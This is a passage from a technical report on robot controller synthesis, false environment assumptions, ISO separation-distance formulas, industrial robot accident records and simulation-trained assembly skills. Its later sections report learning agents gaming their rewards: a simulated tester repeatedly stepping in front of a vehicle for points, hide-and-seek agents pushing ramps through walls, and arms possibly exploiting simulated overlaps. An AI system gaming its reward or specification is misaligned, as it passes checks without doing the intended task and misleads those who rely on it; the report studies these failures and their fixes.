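Removing the robot's rules can cause false alarms. The delivery specification assumed that the robot never carries two items, and a separate rule forbade it to grab a second one. Because the check dropped this rule, the robot could grab two items in a row, and the check reported that it could break the assumption. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption so that it restricted the next moment instead of the current one. In all seven specifications they compared, this warning disappeared and the synthesized strategy stayed the same. The two specifications with the defective memory rule still had another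 warning, and their strategies still contained traps.

Every strategy that failed the audit came from a specification that this check had flagged, but Conner and colleagues leave open whether passing the check always rules out such traps. The check can also be slow, and it had not finished after 12 hours on one hand-written version of the delivery task with doors. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents faster ways to detect the problem. It also presents a way to synthesize "kind" controllers, which do not prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption, even where the specification would let them.

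Non-conflicting synthesis likewise leaves the specification unchanged but changes which strategies are acceptable. It accepts a strategy only if, at every point in every run, the environment can still satisfy its repeating assumptions. With this requirement, the algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues produces the intended maze strategy, in which the robots take turns.

An engineer cannot get the same effect by adding another temporal formula of the usual kind. Suppose one controller parks our robot in the lower left forever, while another parks it there but moves it away whenever the other robot approaches. If the other robot never approaches, the two controllers produce identical runs. Such a formula is evaluated on each run separately, so it holds for both runs or for neither. The controllers differ in what the other robot could have done, and the synthesis algorithm has to take that into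 account.

Ehlers and colleagues earlier built a similar algorithm for what they call cooperative controllers. It deletes every move that would leave the environment with no legal response. It keeps a waiting position only if some path leads from there toward the robot's goal. It also requires a path from every winning position to each of the environment's goals. The resulting controller alternates between pursuing the robot's goals and giving the environment a chance to meet its own.

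Cooperative synthesis takes longer to compute than standard synthesis. In a maze-like workspace of 32 by 32 cells, it took 464 seconds, compared with 28 for standard synthesis. There may also be no cooperative controller, for instance if the environment can get itself stuck and the robot cannot prevent it.

Even the intended strategy can block the other robot if the model omits something that robot needs. While the other robot is in the upper row, ours waits in the lower middle cell for it to reach the upper right. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the other robot might first have to return to the lower left, perhaps to recharge its battery. Our robot would then be in the way. The algorithm ensures only that the other robot has some route to its goals on the map, which does not include batteries.

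An audit examines the finished strategy as a network of states and transitions. The software by Conner and colleagues looks for dead ends, loops with no path to the goal, and violations of the rules for starting actions and reporting their results. If it finds any, it stops the strategy from becoming a working controller. In the maze, the same search would show that our robot has no path to the upper left once it has parked.

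A strategy can pass the audit without guaranteeing success. For example, a coffee-making strategy may contain a path to a finished cup, but if the grinder jams on every attempt, the controller retries forever. Someone also has to define the goal for the software. For the quadcopter, Conner and colleagues accepted either a finished mission or a declared failure, so a pass means the controller always has a way to end the flight, even if it cannot always complete the mission.

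They flew a real quadcopter more than a dozen times with audited controllers that did not use the memory rule. During several flights, the tracking system briefly lost the drone's position. Each time, the drone's software stopped the planned flight path and reported a failure, and the controller logged the failure and landed the drone as intended. The flights were too few to measure reliability. The controller also depended on the drone's software to report the failure, so if the software had wrongly reported success, the controller would have acted on that false report, even while working correctly.

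## False assumptions and rare events in robot workplaces

The controllers in the maze and the delivery task made their own assumptions about their surroundings false. An assumption can also be false because the specification's author was wrong about the surroundings or because the surroundings later changed. A proof that the controller meets its specification doesn't rule out either problem, so someone has to check the assumptions against real rooms, sensors and people.

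### A forklift in a corner

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a small forklift and synthesized its controller from a formal specification. The forklift had to carry cargo between stations, avoid obstacles, and stop when someone pressed an emergency button. It had two distance sensors, one for obstacles and one for cargo, and a light sensor that used the floor to detect stations.

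An early version of the specification assumed that turning would clear the obstacle sensor:

$$\Box\,(\text{turning} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{clear})$$

The specification included the assumption that whenever the forklift turns, the sensor reports no obstacle at the next moment. Maoz and Ringert inspected the controller and found nothing wrong with it. When they ran it on the real forklift, the forklift made a 90-degree turn in a corner of the room, ended up facing another wall, and stopped.

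One weaker assumption, that a turn eventually leads to a clear reading, produced a different failure. After meeting an obstacle, the forklift turned once, stopped, and waited for the obstacle to disappear. This plan was valid under the new assumption, which implied that a single turn was enough. The version that worked assumes only that the sensors will clear if the forklift keeps turning or backing up, so the controller has to keep trying.

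Faulty sensor readings caused a more serious failure. The first version of the forklift paused for two seconds after each action and read its sensors at rest, but a second version read them about every 50 milliseconds. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. This assumption failed when the ultrasonic sensor, at the edge of its detection range, flickered between reporting an obstacle and reporting none. The forklift then kept driving forward without stopping at obstacles.

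The specification included an exact rule against hitting obstacles. But the controller had to follow its rules only while the specification's assumptions held, so when the assumed number of obstacles was wrong, it no longer had to stop for them.

Engineers also have a motive to write assumptions that are too strong. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* warns that they may choose assumptions because these make synthesis succeed, not because they describe the robot's workplace. Maoz and Ringert, by contrast, wanted to assume that the forklift could pick up cargo at every station, but found this too complicated to express. They weakened the forklift's duties instead, allowing it to leave a station without cargo.

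Proofs about other software have the same limit. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three programs for coordinating several computers, all proved correct by their developers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the verified protocols. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the operating system, and the rest were in the specifications and the proof tools. The corresponding code in a robot turns sensor signals into symbols such as "clear" and "station", and the forklift's false readings entered through this code.

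### Making the assumptions true

A defender of complete specifications can reply that the forklift drove around an ordinary room. In a factory, clamps, feeders and fences make the robot's surroundings match the specification, so the engineer doesn't have to predict them.

This works well for the positions of parts. Thanks to a feeder, grasping never failed in the electric-drive benchmark by Schempp and colleagues. Similarly, the forklift got more reliable readings by pausing before each measurement than by measuring on the move.

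A factory repeats its work so often that rare failures add up. Deducing success in the peg cell requires at least five assumptions. If each assumption fails independently once in 10,000 insertions, a run of 100,000 pegs will include about 50 failures. A test of a few hundred insertions would probably show no failures.

Equipment meant to ensure that a robot arm stays within its assumed area can also create a new hazard. In 1984, a robot pinned a die-cast operator against a steel safety pole. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* warns that free-standing posts, installed to restrict an out-of-control arm, can leave gaps where a person may become trapped. It recommends fences with interlocked gates that shut off the robot when opened.

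### How far away a person must be

Some cells have no fence. A sensor tracks people instead, and the robot stops before anyone can reach it. The distance at which it must begin to react is the protective separation distance, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO's technical specification 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

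The first three terms are distances that the person and the robot travel. The person covers S_h while the robot reacts and stops, the robot covers S_r before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. The other three are margins. C allows for how far a hand or body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes out the terms that depend on speed:

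$$S_h = v_h\,(T_r + T_s), \qquad S_r = v_r\,T_r$$

v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot toward each other, T_r is the reaction time, and T_s is the stopping time.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for robot cells, moved the separation formulas into Annex L of its second part. ISO (2025) labels that annex "normative", so a cell has to follow it to comply. The usual speeds for a person come from another standard, ISO 13855, and are 1.6 meters per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026).

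Suppose a robot moves toward a walking person at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 meters to stop. With margins of 0.2 meters in total, the required distance is

$$1.6 \times (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3\ \text{m}$$

Only the person's speed changes in this table:

| Person's speed | Where the speed comes from | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
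| 0.8 m/s | Assumption for a small workspace in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* | 0.9 m |
| 1.6 m/s | Walking, ISO 13855 | 1.3 m |
| 2.0 m/s | Reaching hand or arm, ISO 13855 | 1.5 m |
| 4.0 m/s | A person running | 2.5 m |

If a robot is set for people walking and someone runs at it, it starts to react when the runner is 1.3 meters away. Assuming exact sensors and constant braking, the two collide about 0.27 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at 0.58 meters per second. The robot has followed the formula exactly, and the only way to prevent the collision under that formula is to increase the separation distance. But a robot that stops whenever anyone comes within 2.5 meters may get little done in a busy workshop.

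The formula's assumptions about the robot can also become false. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, surface conditions, wear and dirty sensors among the factors that change how a robot reacts and brakes during use. In its worked example, the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², and the allowance for sensing errors grows by 0.10 meters. The required distance rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 meters, with the weaker braking accounting for 0.70 meters of the increase. A person standing 2 meters away, which was far enough when the robot was commissioned, would now be 0.86 meters too close.

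Because of such changes, engineers have to use pessimistic values. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the reaction times in the formula must account for the software's slowest runs and for hardware faults. Pessimistic values are harder to set for a humanoid robot, whose stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. A humanoid may also walk toward the boundary that protects people from it, so its speed adds to theirs.

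Controllers that include the formula still need a model of how people move. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the smallest distance between person and robot while the robot brakes. The controller assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during braking. Real movement is jerky, and the method relies on the margin C to cover the difference.

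### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

Accident records show which assumptions fail when people get hurt. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries by keyword, then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. The second step matters because keyword searches can return irrelevant cases. The keyword list in *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, includes a death from natural causes and burns from a wrench that touched a live part.

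Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths, or 58.5%, happened during maintenance, and this share grew:

| Years | Deaths | Record mentions maintenance | Record does not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004 | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| 2005–2017 | 22 | 16 | 6 |

These figures partly support the case for fences and fixtures. Between 1993 and 2017, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, while US deaths stayed between seven and nine in every period. Deaths with no mention of maintenance fell from 11 to 6. However, American carmakers adopted robots early, so robot use may have grown more slowly in the United States than elsewhere. The records also became more detailed, especially from 2011, so some earlier deaths may have happened during unrecorded maintenance.

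The records describe the work being done in 17 of the maintenance deaths. In 12 of these, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. This undermines the idea that assumptions fail independently. A jammed part or a dirty sensor already makes one assumption false, usually without harm. But it also stops production and brings a person into the cell, so the more important assumption that nobody is near the arm becomes false too.

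Injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23, involving mobile robots, mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

### Whether the robots departed from their programs

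The clearest case is a death at a water bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. Driverless forklifts there stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. According to the manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing anything, and the forklift would then have to be reset by hand. If they didn't press it, the forklift would resume its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

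According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary account by state investigators, a worker probably reached under the raised forks for a strip of plastic without pressing the stop button. The sensors did not cover the area where the worker was. Once the plastic was out of the way, the vehicle lowered its forks, as it was designed to do when its path was clear.

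The manual's instruction was in effect an environment assumption, because it described what people would do and the vehicle's safety depended on it. The designers could have removed that dependence by requiring a manual reset after every obstacle. That specification would have been better because it assumed less, but it would have required many more resets, since the plastic triggered the alarms so often, and workers might have looked for ways to avoid them.

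A second worker died in March 2018, after a repair. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, from a public register of robot incidents, reproduces OSHA's account. A 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots, adjusted a sensor, and asked the operator to restart the equipment to check whether the problem was gone. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the arm came down on the worker's head. Nothing in the account suggests that the third cycle differed from the first two.

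OSHA's account in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* describes an injury at a plant where a driverless vehicle carried pallets of tile. The vehicle's software had always excluded one area, but in May 2019 someone changed it to mark that area "free". An employee was labeling pallets there when the vehicle, whose data now listed the area as available, set down a full pallet and pinned her between two loads, dislocating and fracturing her hip. The emergency stop at the back of the vehicle also failed when a coworker pressed it, which was a separate equipment fault.

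The map was machine-readable and unambiguous about the place where she stood, but it was wrong, so a more precise map would not have helped her. People who edit such files need a way to check them against the actual floor.

Interlocked gates can fail in a similar way. In a death that Michigan State University investigated, opening the gate should have shut down the robots behind it. The worker went in without putting a personal lock on the gate's key. Coworkers later found the gate closed, with the key inserted and the cell in automatic mode. The safeguard relied on the assumption that the cell was empty when the gate was closed, but the worker was kneeling inside. In another case from Michigan State University, the gate had no interlock. The robot was in automatic mode when a worker cleaned its sensors and moved a connector, and the arm struck the worker in the back.

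| Accident | Assumption behind the safeguards | Did the machine depart from its program? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Workers press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle | No, it resumed as designed |
| Robot cell after a repair, 2018 | Nobody enters while the robots are cycling | The account mentions no departure |
| Vehicle carrying tile, 2019 | Areas marked "free" contain no workers | Not in placing the pallet, but its emergency stop failed |
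| Michigan cell with an interlocked gate | A closed gate means an empty cell | The account mentions no departure |
| Michigan cell without an interlock | Workers switch off automatic mode before they enter | Probably not, since it moved when the worker disturbed a sensor connector |

Other records are less clear about whether the robot followed its program. In 2016, a worker at an Alabama car parts plant entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault after the line had stopped. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) quotes OSHA's statement that the robot "restarted abruptly". The robot may have been programmed to restart once the fault was cleared, but the statement does not confirm this. OSHA found that the company lacked procedures to keep machinery from starting during maintenance.

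In some cases, the worker accidentally gave the robot the signal to start. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout*, a training document, describes an employee who, while freeing a jammed arm, interrupted a light beam and started the robot's cycle. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* records the 1994 death of a worker who apparently activated a robot while holding its controls and bending over a wheel. The controller cannot distinguish a signal that a person triggers by mistake from one triggered by an arriving part.

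Most of these robots appear to have followed their instructions correctly in situations those instructions didn't cover, and none gamed its specification. Somebody had often foreseen the situation but dealt with it by instructing people instead of the robot. In 1979, a robot arm retrieving parts struck and killed a worker, the first person to die in a US robot accident. Layne recounts that the robot kept working and that 30 minutes passed before anyone found the worker.

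### Noticing a false assumption and recovering

If engineers cannot guarantee that the assumptions are true, a robot can at least check them as it works. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) generate a monitor from the same specification as the controller. After each step, the monitor compares what happened with what the assumptions allow.

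In their example, a robot has to travel from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. One route leads through an aisle and another through a walkway. The obstacle starts in the walkway and the specification assumes that it will not move, so the robot plans to use the aisle. Before the robot leaves, the obstacle moves into the aisle. The software then responds in this order:

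1. The monitor reports that the assumption about the obstacle is false.
2. The software relaxes the assumption so that it permits the move it has just observed.
3. It checks whether the robot can still guarantee its task, and finds that it cannot.
4. It creates a new skill, driving through the walkway, and synthesizes a new controller that uses it.

If no new skill would help, the software reports that it cannot recover. At this stage, earlier methods asked a person to add an assumption, such as that the obstacle will keep leaving the aisle, and the robot then waited. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated their method on a real mobile robot in a factory-like setting.

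Searching for new skills becomes too slow when the robot's surroundings have many possible states. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the skills and formal methods to check them. If a proposal fails the check, the software gives the model an explanation of the failure, and the model tries again. In one example, a robot carries a cup between two tables, on the assumption that the cup can become full or empty only while it is on a table. The cup empties in the robot's hand, and a rule forbids the robot to carry an empty cup through the region ahead. In the repaired plan, the robot takes the cup back to be refilled. The paper demonstrates the method on 12 violated assumptions.

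Recovery can also remove something that people needed. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* gives the example of a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, and it must never grant access while the connection is locked. Since both duties are impossible if the connection stays locked forever, the specification assumed that it would never be locked. When it was locked after all, an earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. The new method can find a gentler change:

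$$\Box\,\text{unlocked} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Box\Diamond\,\text{unlocked}$$

The connection may now be locked for a while, as long as it keeps becoming available again, and the controller must still meet all its requirements. In five case studies, the method found repairs that preserved every original guarantee. In a robot cell, a careless repair could kill someone. If the false assumption were "nobody is in the safety zone", such a repair might restore production by deleting the rule that stops the arm.

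Monitors also miss some failures. Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor checks assumptions that should hold at every step, such as "the obstacle stays where it is". No monitor can detect the failure of an assumption that something will eventually happen, because it may still happen later. A monitor also checks only what the specification represents, so in the Washington warehouse it would have correctly reported that the obstacle was gone.

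Another approach is to design a controller that tolerates a limited number of violations of its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert mention a method by Ehlers and Topcu for synthesizing such controllers. A controller of this kind might have ignored a few false readings from the forklift's sensor and kept stopping at obstacles.

### Searching for situations nobody listed

Engineers can also look for dangerous situations before the robot starts work. Simulating every possible situation would take too long, so Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated worker to get hit by the robot. The robot was a vehicle that delivers parts in a car factory. Its controller used ceiling cameras to predict where people would walk. As a backup, laser scanners stopped the vehicle whenever something entered the fields around it.

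The simulated worker chose a walking speed and a turning rate at each step, and earned points for dangerous situations. Huck and colleagues did not count collisions in which the vehicle was stationary or the worker ran into it from behind, since these were not the vehicle's fault. The worker learned to approach through a gap between two scanner fields, where the vehicle could not detect it. The better of two training methods found more collisions than random walking did in 24 of 27 test configurations.

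The learned worker did not find many more kinds of collision than the random one. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types and compared the methods in nine settings. The learned worker found more types in four settings, fewer in one, and the same number in the other four. So a learning program finds many examples of one flaw but may still miss a different one.

The tester also gamed its specification. In the first version, a collision earned 100 to 200 points and ended the run, while being close to the moving vehicle earned up to one point at every step. The simulated worker learned to step in front of the vehicle until it stopped, move aside so that it started again, and repeat this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run. After this change, they saw no more gaming, and the tests ran faster.

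Searches of this kind also depend on assumptions. The simulated worker could walk at no more than 1.5 meters per second, slightly below ISO's walking speed, so the search could not have shown what happens when somebody runs. The simulated worker also could not climb into a cell to clean a sensor. An engineer could easily add these behaviors, but would first have to think of them, perhaps by reading accident reports.

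### Foreseeable misuse in standards and law

Safety rules do not require engineers to anticipate every hazard. ISO 10218-2 applies to hazards that arise when people use a robot cell as intended, or misuse it in specified ways that are "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", the company that assembles the cell. The standard has separate clauses on unexpected start-up, restarting, maintenance and people trapped inside the safeguarded space, which cover most of the situations in the accident records. ISO also states that it cannot list all significant hazards because applications differ too much.

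The standard does not address every kind of robot accident. It excludes the mobility of driverless trucks, so it would largely not cover the vehicles in the bottling plant and the tile plant. It also excludes consumer products and places open to the public, and is written on the assumption that everyone near the robot is a working adult. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) reproduces the European edition for Slovakia. An annex in that edition links the standard's clauses to the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

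The EU Machinery Regulation (2023), which is due to replace that directive, puts a similar duty on manufacturers. Their risk assessment must cover the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the law defines as use that departs from the instructions but may result from readily predictable human behavior. A manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable that a worker would pull away a strip of plastic without pressing the emergency stop, particularly where the strips constantly set off alarms. For machines that operate with some autonomy, the assessment must also cover hazards from foreseeable changes in the machine's behavior after sale.

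## Learned assembly skills that exploit the simulator

A robot that learns by trial and error usually practices in a simulator, so it learns whatever works there. A simulator sometimes lets a steel peg pass through an aluminum wall. Nobody needs to write a rule against this in a real cell, because it is physically impossible there.

### Practicing on a computer

To teach an arm to insert a peg, engineers load CAD models of the arm, the peg and the hole into a simulator. Each attempt, or episode, starts with the peg at a random position near the hole. Many times a second, the controller receives the arm's joint angles and an estimate of the hole's position, and chooses a small movement. The simulator calculates the result of each movement and its reward. A learning program then adjusts the controller to make movements that led to high rewards more likely.

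Trial-and-error learning takes many episodes, so the simulator has to be fast. *Finite element* software, the most accurate kind, also calculates how parts deform, but it may take 1 to 10 minutes to simulate a single nut and bolt. This kind of learning benefits from simulating 100 to 1,000 such contacts in real time, according to *Factory* (2022), which presents a faster simulator for assembly.

Fast simulators treat parts as rigid and calculate their positions in steps. At 120 steps per second, a peg moving at 100 mm per second travels 0.83 mm between steps, so it can be outside a wall at one step and partly inside it at the next. The simulator then pushes the two solids apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, of two widely used simulators, MuJoCo removes the overlap over several steps, while PhysX removes it within one step unless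 that would require pushing the solids apart faster than a set limit. Neither guarantees that a step will end without an overlap, although some other methods do.

Suppose engineers trained the peg cell's arm this way and rewarded it for passing the completion test. The test checks the peg's depth, so it would pass a simulated peg that reached the right depth through the side of the housing.

### Measuring the overlap

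*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers trained in simulation to pick up pegs and gears and insert them with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm, then used on a real arm. The researchers' usual training methods worked for picking up and placing parts, but only about 12% of insertions succeeded. They warn that a robot can exploit inaccurately simulated collisions to raise its reward, and that what it learns this way is unlikely to work in reality.

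Their completion test for a peg has the same weakness as the peg cell's. It requires the peg's base to be within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole and marker points on the two parts to be close together, but it does not ask how the peg got there. So Tang and colleagues also had the software measure overlap in every episode:

1. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It calculates where these points are relative to the part that contains the hole.
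3. For each point that lies inside that part's solid material, it calculates the distance to the nearest surface.
4. It records the largest of these distances, d, as the depth of the overlap.

They tried two ways of using this number. One was to discard an episode if d was more than 1 mm, so that the learning program never used its reward. The other was to multiply the episode's total reward by

$$1-\tanh(d/\varepsilon)$$

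The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 toward 1 as d grows, so the reward is smaller for deeper overlaps. The constant ε sets how quickly it shrinks. The table shows the reduced reward that a 10-point episode would receive if ε were 1 mm, and the success rates Tang and colleagues measured in 5,000 simulated trials per condition.

| Training condition | 0.2 mm overlap | 0.8 mm overlap | 1.5 mm overlap | Success |
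|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore overlaps | 10 | 10 | 10 | At most 40% |
| Discard deep overlaps | 10 | 10 | Discarded | At most 40% |
| Reduce the reward | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 | At most 40% |
| Discard deep overlaps and reduce the reward for the rest | 8.0 | 3.4 | Discarded | 84.9% to 87.6% |

The success rates depend on which insertions count. The strictest rule counted an insertion only if the overlap stayed below 0.5 mm, while the most lenient counted every insertion, however deep the overlap. Success rates in the first three conditions were at or below 40% under both rules.

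If the arm had learned to reach the bottom of the hole by going through the wall, it would have scored well under the lenient rule and badly under the strict one, but the results don't follow this pattern. The experiment shows that overlapping episodes can ruin training, but not that the arm learned to complete the task by cheating. The arm may have earned partial rewards for pushing the peg into the wall, since this brings the peg closer to its goal, and never found the way in. Tang and colleagues don't describe what the unsuccessful controllers did or explain why neither remedy worked alone.

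### Simulator errors that help and errors that hurt

Simulated games provide clearer evidence of exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek with movable ramps and boxes. The seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over walls. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at a precise angle so that it passed through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. The reward for staying hidden matched what the researchers wanted, so correcting it would not have fixed the fault. Dharna and colleagues classify such cases separately from those in which the reward itself is wrong.

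Simulator errors can also make a robot fail a task. Zhou and colleagues examined a test in which a controller called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket. In one attempt, the controller put the can in correctly and let go, but within a single step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second. The can flew out, and the test recorded a failure. Of the controller's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 included an error of this kind.

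The cause was a rounding rule in PhysX, which uses triangles to calculate distances and treats very small ones as having no area. In the version the test used, the cutoff was about 173 square millimeters, which is large compared with the triangles in a thin basket wall. The software therefore calculated that the can was about 2 cm inside the wall when the two were typically 15 mm apart, and it threw the can out to remove the overlap. With the cutoff from a later version, about 0.06 square millimeters, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 of 100 before.

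Some of the errors helped the controller. It also succeeded in 19 attempts that contained an error, in some cases because the can landed back in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same movements with a limit on how fast the software could push objects apart, 10 of the 19 failed. These successes were luck, but a program learning in this simulator would have been rewarded for them as for any others.

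### Where the specification was incomplete

In *IndustReal*, the CAD models fully defined the shape of every peg and hole, though some of the overlap between parts may come from converting these models into the coarser triangle meshes that the simulator uses. The simulator's physics model handled contact inaccurately, and more detailed CAD models would not have fixed that.

The surroundings premise in the argument for complete specifications was false during training. The missing assumption is that two solids cannot occupy the same space. Nobody writes this down because it always holds in the factory, but it can fail in the simulator. Comparing the cell's files with the real cell would not reveal the problem.

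The kind of misbehavior also changes when the controller moves to a real arm. In the simulator, a controller that had learned to push pegs through walls would be gaming its specification. On the real arm, the same movements would be an execution error, because they would press the peg against the housing until it jammed or the force exceeded the limit. A factory would notice this more easily than a robot that passes the test without doing the job.

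A simulator has one advantage over a real cell, which is that its software knows the exact position of every part. Engineers can therefore add the missing rule and check it at every step:

$$\Box\,(\text{overlap} \le 0.5\ \text{mm})$$

Tang and colleagues' method uses the reward for the same purpose. It would not have caught the false contact in the basket, where the positions were correct but the distance calculation was wrong.

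### Rewards computed from the shape of a part

Even with exact shapes, engineers must decide how to score a peg that is only partly in place. They commonly put marker points on the peg and reward the arm for bringing each one closer to its final position. Tang and colleagues found that the choice of markers can specify too little or too much.

If the markers all lie along the peg's central axis, turning a rectangular peg by 90 degrees doesn't move them, so the reward is the same even though the peg cannot enter the hole. Spreading the markers out fixes this but creates a problem for round pegs, which fit at any rotation. A quarter turn of a round peg 10 mm across moves a marker on its surface by about 7 mm, so the arm loses reward for a rotation that doesn't affect the fit.

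Tang and colleagues instead used a signed distance field, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface of an object. They calculated the field for the peg in its final position. During training, the software averages the field's distances for 1,000 points on the peg's surface. A fully inserted round peg scores perfectly at any rotation because all its points lie on the surface of the peg in its final position, while a rectangular peg turned the wrong way scores worse.

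| Basis of the reward | Full insertion | At least partial insertion | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 markers along the axis | 15.4% | 64.4% | 16.3 mm |
| 13 markers along three axes | 54.2% | 83.8% | 11.7 mm |
| Distance between the corner points of the two meshes | 1.8% | 47.8% | 31.0 mm |
| Full shape of the peg | 88.6% | 96.6% | 3.8 mm |

The software could calculate all four rewards from the same CAD models, so a complete description of the parts does not determine which reward to use. Results ranged from almost constant failure to fairly reliable success, depending on the reward.

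However, some of the gain may come from a second difference between the rewards. The full-shape reward is the negative logarithm of the average distance, while the other three use plain distances. With a logarithm, halving the error earns about 0.69 points whether it falls from 10 mm to 5 mm or from 1 mm to 0.5 mm. With plain distances, the second improvement earns a tenth as much as the first, so the arm gets little reward for removing the last millimeter of error.

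The order of practice also matters. With a marker-based reward, Ma and colleagues' arm set its peg down beside the hole. Training it first with a shallower target and then with the full depth raised success under the same reward to 96.5%, almost as high as with their own reward. Tang and colleagues found that success depended on where the peg started. It was 66.8% when every episode started with the peg above the hole, and 32.4% when training began with the peg partly inserted and its starting position was gradually raised. Mixing high and low starting positions from the beginning gave 88.6%.

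### From the simulator to real parts

On the real arm, Tang and colleagues' controllers succeeded 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the task, over 600 trials. The arm picked up a part in 158 of 160 attempts and inserted one in 100 of 120. It completed the full sequence of picking up, carrying and inserting a part in 107 of 120 attempts. It also inserted two kinds of electrical plug that it had never practiced with.

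Most of the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole, which can happen even when a controller has not exploited the simulator. Tang and colleagues suggest that adding touch sensors and simulating friction more accurately would help. They compared the four treatments of overlap only in simulation, so the real-world trials show that the final controllers work but don't measure how much the overlap check contributed.

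Getting this far required two other corrections to the physics. Engineers often add friction and damping to a simulator to keep its calculations stable, using values that have no physical basis. Tang and colleagues removed these. The real arm's joints also had friction that was missing from the training. Normally, each command sets a target slightly ahead of the arm's current position. If friction holds the arm still, the next target is no farther away, and the arm may never reach it. Tang and colleagues instead added each movement to the previous target, so the target moves ahead and the pull grows until the arm follows. This left an average error of about 2 mm, compared with 4.45 mm for the manufacturer's controller.

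### How newer methods handle the gap

One approach is to vary the physics so that the robot cannot rely on any one version of it. Ma and colleagues change the friction, the stiffness of the arm and the strength of the force signal between episodes, and switch the signal off in some of them. A trick that works only at one level of friction then earns little reward on average. But varying the settings will not stop solids from overlapping if they can do so at every setting.

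Other researchers make simulated contact more realistic. *ConCent* (2026) adjusts the simulated contact to match a single demonstration on a real robot and trains the controller to stay close to that contact, so that errors elsewhere in the simulation matter less. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains a model on simulated and real data to predict how objects move, because adjusting a few physical constants is not enough for tasks with a lot of contact. *Real-IKEA* (2026) provides 1,079 simulated furniture models based on real products, and warns that grasps developed with unrealistic contact slip when a real drawer is heavy.

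A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, so that the robot can plan. In *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained one on 90 pairs of parts. It inserted 56% of parts it had never seen, compared with 7% for an earlier method, without needing CAD models of the new parts. These results are from simulation only, and Hansen and colleagues say one obstacle to using the system on a real arm is that contact is hard to simulate. They kept the overlap penalty from *IndustReal* and multiplied the whole reward by it, so an insertion with a deep overlap gets little reward.

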